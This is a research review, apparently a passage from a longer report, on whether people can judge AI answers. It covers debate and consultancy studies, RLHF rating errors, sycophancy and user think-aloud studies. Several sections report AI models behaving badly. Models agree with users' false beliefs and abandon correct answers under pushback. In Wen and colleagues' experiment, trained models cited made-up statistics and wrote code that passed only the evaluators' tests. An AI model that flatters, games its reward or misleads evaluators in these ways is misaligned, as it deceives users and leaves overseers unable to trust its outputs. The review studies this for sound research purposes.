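Judges may already have opinions about vaccines, which they would not have about an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examined this with claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time before a debate and 71.1% after it. Among those who heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

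*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on one question each about little-known developments in science and technology. The adviser was Claude Opus 4.5, a much more recent model than GPT-4. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They then chose between two specific claims, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

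Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Only the rise was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people overcome false beliefs, but the evidence is weaker than the rise suggests. The debate group started well below 50%, so even a confusing text that left people guessing would have raised their score to about 50%. Their final score matches 53 right answers from 92 people, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. After the arguments, the debate group scored about 9 points higher than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

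The table summarizes the results. Where it gives two starting figures, the first is for the group that heard one adviser and the second for the group that heard two.

| Study | Advisers | Right without arguments, or before them | Right after one adviser | Right after two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Professional writers | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
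| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly debaters | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges | AI | 63.4% and 64.2% | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% and 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better than consultancy in every comparison except the one with GPT-4. People's overall performance varied much more. Michael's and Khan's judges had verified quotations from a source text, plenty of practice and no opinion to defend. Carro's participants had neither the quotations nor the practice, and many had a misconception to overcome. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. But chatbot users are usually in a position more like that of Carro's participants.

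A second adviser who argued for treatment A would help the patient. This adviser would have reason to look for a weakness in the comparison, and could point out that doctors had given A mostly to severe cases. Palod's participants had less help, because they saw one model's arguments for and against an answer, and neither side replied to the other. But if the second adviser couldn't show the patient the study's figures, the first could reply that the two groups were equally ill, and she would have to decide which of two confident claims to believe.

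### Changing opinions

Other experiments measure whether an AI can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations between 6,923 people and either AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance and could win £1,000.

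The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide and how quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Earlier work also links AI's persuasiveness to the information it provides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the factual richness of a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or how closely it tailored them to the person. Lin and colleagues found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

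These results don't show that people misjudged anything. The question of whether a government should raise a tax has no known right answer, so researchers can't calculate a wrong-acceptance rate for it. A voter who changes her mind after reading five true and relevant claims may have responded as she should. If the claims were false, she was misled, but her opinion might have moved by the same amount. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check the claims in the messages or test what people believe about the facts afterwards.

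A message that makes more factual claims can be less accurate. Suppose one message makes 10 factual claims, nine of them true, and another makes 25, of which 20 are true. The second is less accurate (80% against 90%), but it has more than twice as many true claims and five false ones instead of one. Either the additional true claims or the additional false ones could make it more persuasive. The link between information and persuasion therefore doesn't show by itself whether the most persuasive messages were less accurate.

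False claims could well make a message more persuasive to people who can't tell they are false, since Bower's less knowledgeable readers gave some credit to false details. Checking also takes longer as the number of claims grows. At three minutes per claim, a reader would need half an hour to check the first message and an hour and a quarter to check the second.

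## Ratings and preferences used to train and rank AI models

The advisers in the experiments above argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. A model could also learn to write convincing wrong answers without being told to, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are good. Those people often can't check the answers either, and their mistakes can affect the answers chatbots later give everyone else.

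### How a rating becomes a training signal

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Paid workers see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. They use the preference model at this stage because having people judge every answer would cost too much.

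A common formula connects scores with choices:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the formula predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match raters' actual choices, but those choices don't show the raters' reasons. Suppose a rater compares the chatbot's five steps in favour of treatment B with an answer that begins with the question of how ill the patients in each group were. If she chooses the five steps because they are clearer, the preference model learns to score them higher, whether or not they are right.

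The table uses invented figures to show how this could reward a model for being wrong. It compares two ways of answering the same questions and reduces each rating to whether the rater accepts the answer as correct.

| Way of answering | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 84% |
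| Persuasive | 65% | 95% | 75% | 88% | 70% |

Training a model to get its answers accepted would push it towards the persuasive style, even though that style produces fewer right answers and makes acceptance a worse guide to whether an answer is right. If raters rejected every wrong answer, they would accept slightly more answers in the plain style (63%) than in the persuasive style (62%). The result therefore depends on how often raters accept wrong answers.

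### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked what a single quality rating measures. One group of online workers rated news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Ratings fell most when the model had refused a reasonable request. Factual errors and misreported source material lowered them much less.

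The researchers also swapped in some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts less accurate, so the workers had probably formed a low opinion of the whole answer before judging its facts.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously. Workers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the results for factual errors, excluding refusals.

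| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to the workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the writing became more assertive, workers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per row, so the rise in the errors they found could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns in the last row is too large to be. The researchers also knew which result they expected, so some caution is warranted. They seem to have counted an error as reported by workers only if about half or more of roughly four workers marked it, so individual workers may have noticed more errors than the table suggests.

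These workers' instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At the reported median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes for both answers. Complex language, unlike assertive language, made no significant difference to how many factual errors they reported.

Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings and assertiveness rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call the second finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, which made the model they describe as the most humble.

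People who know something about the subject can also miss errors in AI answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of its answers with ones written by people. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred wrong answers, they mentioned that the answers were thorough and well written.

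The programmers usually chose the human answer and noticed the misinformation more often than not. There were only twelve of them, and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which made far more programming mistakes than current models do. The useful finding is that people gave thoroughness as a reason for their choices. Thoroughness is a sensible thing to want in an answer, but a preference model trained on these choices would learn to reward it whether or not the contents were true.

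### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may also favour answers that tell people what they already believe. Researchers call this sycophancy when a model does it to win approval. Sharma and colleagues looked for its cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and no single feature changed its predicted chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

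One study had a model write two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions. One response corrected the misconception with an explanation, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The argument was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a preference model. Online workers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between the two. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

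The paper's most striking figures come from the preference model behind Claude 2, not from people. The model scored the false argument above the short correction 95% of the time. Only the false argument gave reasons, so this result may mostly show that including an explanation raises the score. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the false argument still scored higher 45% of the time.

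In a last test, the researchers had a model generate 4,096 answers meant to agree with each misconception, then used such a preference model to pick the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, when none of the answers were truthful. So in about half of these cases, the preference model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

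Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is one of the few checks a non-expert can make, and sycophancy weakens it too. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Since the model backed down so often when it was right, its admission is almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. Claude 1.3 dates from 2023, and current models may behave differently.

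Newer work suggests that raters are less responsible for sycophancy than earlier work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. They used an AI judge to score how agreeable each answer was in three large collections of human choices, using only conversations in which the user had made a claim. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma's team used. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment gathered choices from people in five countries. The last column of the table below is calculated from the others and excludes ties.

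| Collection | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | When the two differed, the more agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. However, their breakdown for Chatbot Arena shows no sign that voters want less agreement when the user is wrong. When users made valid factual claims, they chose the more agreeable answer 14.2 points more often than the less agreeable one. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, the largest the paper lists for any kind of claim. The second gap may not be larger than the first, because the paper reports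 only that each group contains more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for groups close to that size would be about 14 points.

In Community Alignment the same gap was −2.3 points. The researchers suggest that people's choices depend on what they think their role is. Someone voting on Chatbot Arena is judging a reply to her own message, while Community Alignment asked participants about values. If the researchers are right, developers could reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how.

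Many developers now replace some of the human raters with AI models, but someone still has to tell those models what to reward. In the same paper, the researchers trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

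### Public rankings and the correction for style

The votes on Chatbot Arena also produce a public ranking of models. The ranking uses the same kind of formula as a preference model, but scores each chatbot instead of each answer. A chatbot gets a higher score if it wins more votes or beats stronger opponents. Companies use such scores to evaluate and advertise their models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) caution that the votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on each.

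Style can affect these votes. The workers in Hosking's study preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one always writes longer answers and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the wordier chatbot would be rated 70 points higher.

Chatbot Arena's correction, known as style control, adds terms for features such as length, headings and lists to the formula:

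log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + *b* × (how much longer A's answer is) + similar terms for formatting

The method estimates both *b* and the chatbots' scores from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from the scores because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If the wordier chatbot wins 60% of votes when its answer is longer and 40% when its answer is shorter, the formula attributes the difference to length and gives both chatbots the same score. If it wins 60% in both cases, the formula gives it a higher score.

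Adjusting for style estimates how chatbots would rank if their answers had similar length and formatting, not which chatbot is right more often. A longer answer may deserve its extra votes because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment removes that advantage too. It misses influences that are harder to count, such as assertive wording and agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee's analysis still found the influence of agreement in Arena votes in 2026. If voters can't see that an answer is wrong, their votes don't reflect the error, and adjusting for style can't fix that.

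### Does training on ratings teach models to mislead?

Raters make mistakes that a model could exploit. To test whether RLHF leads a model to exploit these mistakes, Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged its answers before and after training.

For the reading task, a small model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) answered two-choice questions about stories and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a preference model based on people's judgments of arguments about stories, from the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, and another with a general preference model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Another small model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

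Human evaluators then judged the answers. In the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per question and could see the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading, so the evaluators had time to read perhaps a fifth of one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

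| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of story arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. (The paper's abstract gives these increases as percentages.) The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training.

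The paper also reports how much more often people accepted answers overall, which helps show whether they had merely become less strict. In the first row, acceptance rose by 6.0 points and mistaken judgments by 15.6. Accepting one more wrong answer adds a mistake, while accepting one more right answer removes one. So if the share of right answers stayed the same, people accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones in every 100 they saw. For programming, the same calculation gives 14 more wrong answers and no change in right ones. The evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas in many of the earlier experiments people became more cautious or more trusting about right and wrong answers alike.

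The evaluators' comments suggest why the trained models' errors were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluators' first test.

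As a check, the researchers also trained models on whether their answers were actually right. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

### The challenge to that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the reading experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They checked the published code for the cause and found two problems.

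The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model in training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The preference models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without the story. Because the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the preference models had no way to check its answer, writing persuasively was almost the only way to get a higher score.

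Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general preference model, but gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They had to use a newer model, Llama 3.1, to fit the longer text. They also told it to reason before answering and rewrote the preference model's instructions.

They made another run to separate these changes, keeping the new model and instructions but cutting and hiding the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. However, the original pattern, in which the training score rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so something about the new model or instructions had removed it. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text, but it supports their broader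 point that the pattern was fragile.

Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They had hidden the stories from the preference model to imitate a person with too little time to check a long document, and the judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read the stories either. They said that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies may face the same limits. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception.

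The reply is more convincing about hiding the stories than about shortening them. People who rate AI answers often can't check them, so an experiment on that problem needs a judge that can't check them either. But the debate judges had verified quotations and the preference model didn't, so an invented quotation could score as high with that model as a real one. Shortening the stories limits what the model knows, and a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The paper mentioned neither choice and described its training as standard.

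Evaluators did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers in the original experiment, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. Their corrected model was right more often, but they don't know whether its remaining mistakes had become more convincing. Suppose people accepted 70% of those mistakes, as they did in the original experiment, compared with 47% before training. Because only 28% of answers would be wrong instead of 51%, people would accept a wrong answer about 20% of the time instead of 24%. Training could therefore make mistakes harder to spot and still leave people with fewer false beliefs.

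The criticism also applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code left most problem descriptions intact but cut off about a third of them. It also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. The reward counted only the two easiest tests, so failing only the harder ones did not reduce the model's reward. A company that runs the full set of tests during training would avoid this problem, but it has no equivalent tests for much of what people ask chatbots, including which treatment to choose.

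Both sides agree that training a model to win approval from a judge who can't check its answers creates an incentive for misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their own users, which they distinguish from paid workers' ratings. They doubt that the original experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF. To find out, researchers would need to train a model that can read its sources, using raters as hurried as real ones, and then measure how many of its right answers and how many of its wrong ones people accept.

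## What users say they look at: interviews, think-aloud studies and surveys

The experiments above measured how people react to features that researchers chose in advance. Interviews and surveys can show what people notice for themselves. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, so they don't have to reconstruct their reasons later. Researchers then sort the recorded comments into themes.

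However, people can only report influences they are aware of. They may also work more carefully than usual with a researcher listening, or give whichever reasons sound most sensible. The eye-tracking study at Loughborough showed that even mathematicians can be wrong about how they read proofs.

What people say also depends on how researchers ask. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's ratings of chatbots were more lenient than their opinions in interviews, and only weakly correlated with them. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which covers information sources in general, almost no interviewee in the United States or India could explain how they judge credibility, beyond a vague sense that some news outlets are politically slanted.

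### Sixteen people using ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues chose the features for their experiment after a think-aloud study in June 2024. They asked 16 people to use ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o, to answer three questions each. One question was about general facts, one about health or law (such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado) and one about mathematics. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT provided, but they couldn't search the internet themselves.

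Participants gave three main reasons for relying on or doubting an answer: supporting detail, inconsistencies and sources. One called explanations "very important for having reliability on the answer". Another said one explanation was good enough to hand in as homework. The same participant rejected a different answer because ChatGPT had been inconsistent, adding, "I don't trust it as much." A third noticed that ChatGPT had changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned it three more times and reached the right answer.

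Participants missed many of ChatGPT's errors even as they gave these reasons for their judgments. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and they agreed with it in nine. In the remaining task it gave no answer. Thirteen wrong answers are too few to give a reliable rate. On a seven-point scale, people's average confidence was 6.15 when they followed a wrong answer and 5.97 when they followed a right one.

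Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up messages, such as a request for sources or a claim that ChatGPT was wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, people changed their answer only three times, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer or gave them more information. Most of the participants' original answers were right, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

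Participants rarely asked for sources until the researchers suggested it. Over both rounds, they answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. For example, ChatGPT got a mathematics problem wrong because it used the wrong size for a Go board, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking a source. Another four times, participants checked sources but still followed a wrong answer. Those who checked may already have been suspicious, so we can't tell from these counts how much the sources helped.

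### Health, law and money

In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud as they used a chatbot to research imagined health problems, such as migraines or high blood pressure. Five began with trial questions, such as "what are migraines?", to see whether the chatbot's answers matched what they already knew. Five compared its answers with familiar websites such as Mayo Clinic's. Six checked whether the first few lines restated their question accurately, and took this as a sign that the rest would be relevant.

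Three people asked for references, but one participant couldn't understand them and remained unconvinced. Four people, all older adults, lost confidence when the chatbot used medical terms they didn't know. Another participant was wary of the chatbot's confident tone: "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right."

Much of this would not have shown up in a questionnaire. Before they began, participants rated their awareness of their own thinking at an average of 16 out of 19, but once they started talking, they described many difficulties deciding what to ask and what to believe.

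Surveys can reach far more people, but they usually offer a fixed list of answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. When asked when it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% chose health, 77% legal matters and 72% financial decisions, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. About 95% said they checked some of a chatbot's answers but not all of them. They most often checked by searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or seeing what other people had said online. They were least likely to ask the chatbot how confident it was or to compare several chatbots.

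A survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that some people trust AI on financial matters for reasons unrelated to its answers. According to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* (2026), 56% of investors aged 18 to 40 trusted AI tools to help with investing, compared with 47% for television and radio. *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors*, from the law firm Katten, adds that 38% thought it acceptable to invest based on AI outputs alone, and that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. A regulator's check would be a good reason to trust this information, and Goldman would count it as a third party's assessment.

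### What people do with sources

People say that sources matter, but they often don't open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate. With every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. Tracking the mouse doesn't capture all attention to sources, since a student can read a source's name without hovering over it or clicking on it.

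Records of ordinary chats also show little visible checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This is consistent with the survey, because someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say she checks some. The records also don't show whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere.

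In the same chats, about 32% of the chatbots' answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a small check confirmed only two-thirds of the apparent appeals. The second may be too low, because some sources were missing from the released records. Even so, the chatbots often appealed to an authority without giving users a source they could inspect.

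A source can also raise trust without anyone reading it, and people who care about sources may still judge them at a glance. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers more when the answers included citations. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators asked chatbots for reliable references, then gave good credibility ratings to answers whose references the researchers considered mediocre.

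### How much the reported cues are worth

The table lists the cues people mentioned and whether each one helps identify right answers. In the think-aloud studies, the counts include only people who mentioned a cue, so others may have used it without saying so.

| Cue | How common it was | How researchers asked | Does it indicate a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting detail | Main theme, no count | Think-aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Length doesn't; true details might |
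| Clear restatement of the question | 6 of 15 people | Think-aloud (Ramesh and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Confident tone, as a reason for doubt | Common among the 4 first-time users | Think-aloud (Ramesh and colleagues) | Unreliable in either direction |
| Agreement with what the reader knows | 5 of 15 people | Think-aloud (Ramesh and colleagues) | Depends on the reader's knowledge |
| Agreement with a trusted website | 5 of 15 people | Think-aloud (Ramesh and colleagues) | Probably, if the site covers the same point |
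| Sources | Main theme, no count | Think-aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Their presence may not; reading them can help |
| Sources | Among the three most common checks | Survey with seven options (Warren and colleagues) | As above |
| No contradictions | Main theme, no count | Think-aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Slightly; a contradiction is a better warning |
| Same answer when asked again | Mentioned, no count | Think-aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Not tested with users |

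Contradictions have the most direct evidence as a sign that an answer is wrong. In Kim's later experiment, they appeared only in explanations for wrong answers, but in just three of those 12. Finding none would therefore raise the chance that an answer was right only from 50% to 57%. People also have to notice a contradiction and act on it, which many in that experiment didn't.

Detail is harder to assess as a sign of a good answer. Extra length didn't help Steyvers's participants, and the specific facts that helped Bower's readers are less useful to a non-expert who can't tell whether a chatbot's facts are true. Clear presentation is no more reliable, since the format Lim's participants preferred wasn't the one that best helped them locate errors.

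Tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Columbia Journalism Review reports that chatbots may sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right, so people who distrusted every confident answer would reject many right ones. Tone would be more useful if developers matched it to how likely the model was to be right, as in Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis.

Readers can catch some mistakes by checking an answer against what they already know, but a trial question such as "what are migraines?" is too easy to reveal much. Most chatbots will get it right, including ones that fail on harder questions about treatment. If the reader has a false belief, she may accept an answer because it repeats her mistake. A chatbot may also agree with her because she has told it what she thinks.

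Asking a chatbot the same question again could help if its wrong answers are partly due to chance, but a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. In an invented example, a chatbot repeats its answer 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. If the first answer has a 70% chance of being right, getting it again raises that chance to 76%, while getting a different answer lowers it to 28%. Nobody seems to have measured how well this method works for ordinary users.

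How the user asks matters. Some of Kim's participants told ChatGPT that it was wrong, but a chatbot may abandon a right answer just to agree with the user. Asking the same question in a new chat avoids the pressure to agree. The patient could try this, but the second reply might well repeat the first one's mistake.

### Influences that people rarely mention

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were wrong. One gave the acceleration as force times mass instead of force divided by mass, and another recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

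On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time. Each person rated a single answer, and some people give higher ratings than others, so one person comparing several answers might do better.

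Most participants also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label or a percentage, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. The sign affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, although few people in the survey said they asked chatbots for a confidence level.

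The eight people the researchers interviewed disagreed about what a sign of confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed a source. One thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check for herself.

The apparent author also affects trust. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by professionals or by a language model, and sometimes labelled it incorrectly. People trusted text more when the label said a human professional had written it, but they also trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text. People who sincerely say they prefer advice from a professional may therefore prefer the way a chatbot writes.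 The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether that preference was a mistake.

The format of a claim can also make it more believable. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, tested this with 405 people. Participants could generally tell true health information from false, but they found false information more credible when it looked like a chatbot's reply or a forum post than when it looked like a news article.

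Some people decide whether to check an AI's answer before they have looked at it closely. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked people who had used an AI for medical questions why they had or hadn't checked its answers. Some who hadn't wrote "I trusted the AI" or "AI was enough", while others said they were cautious because AI had given them wrong answers before. Past errors can be a sensible reason for caution, but people can only take into account the errors they discovered.

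## Who is misled: cognitive reflection and receptivity to nonsense

People who know equally little about a subject can disagree about whether to believe the same AI answer, and psychologists have tests that might predict who is easier to mislead. One measures cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuitive answer. Another measures receptivity to nonsense, the tendency to find depth or truth in impressive-sounding but meaningless statements. Both tests are older than ChatGPT, and most research on them is not about AI.

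### The cognitive reflection test

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a test of three short problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Many people think of 10 cents straight away. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

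*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

This gives 2*b* = 0.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American students. 17% solved all three problems, and 33% solved none. People who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%.

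The test also depends on mathematics, because someone who doubts her first answer still has to find the right one. Scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 0.24 with the verbal section. Frederick accepts that mathematical skill helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. People did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. The algebra is the same, but no wrong answer comes to mind so easily. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

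Familiarity is another problem, since anyone who has seen the bat and ball before may simply remember the answer.

Some researchers instead measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, by asking people how well certain statements describe them. One statement in the questionnaire used by *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) is "Thinking is not my idea of fun." In Frederick's data, need for cognition correlated at only 0.22 with the reflection test, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

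### Sentences that only sound deep

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested whether people see meaning where there is none. They used websites that arrange buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty."

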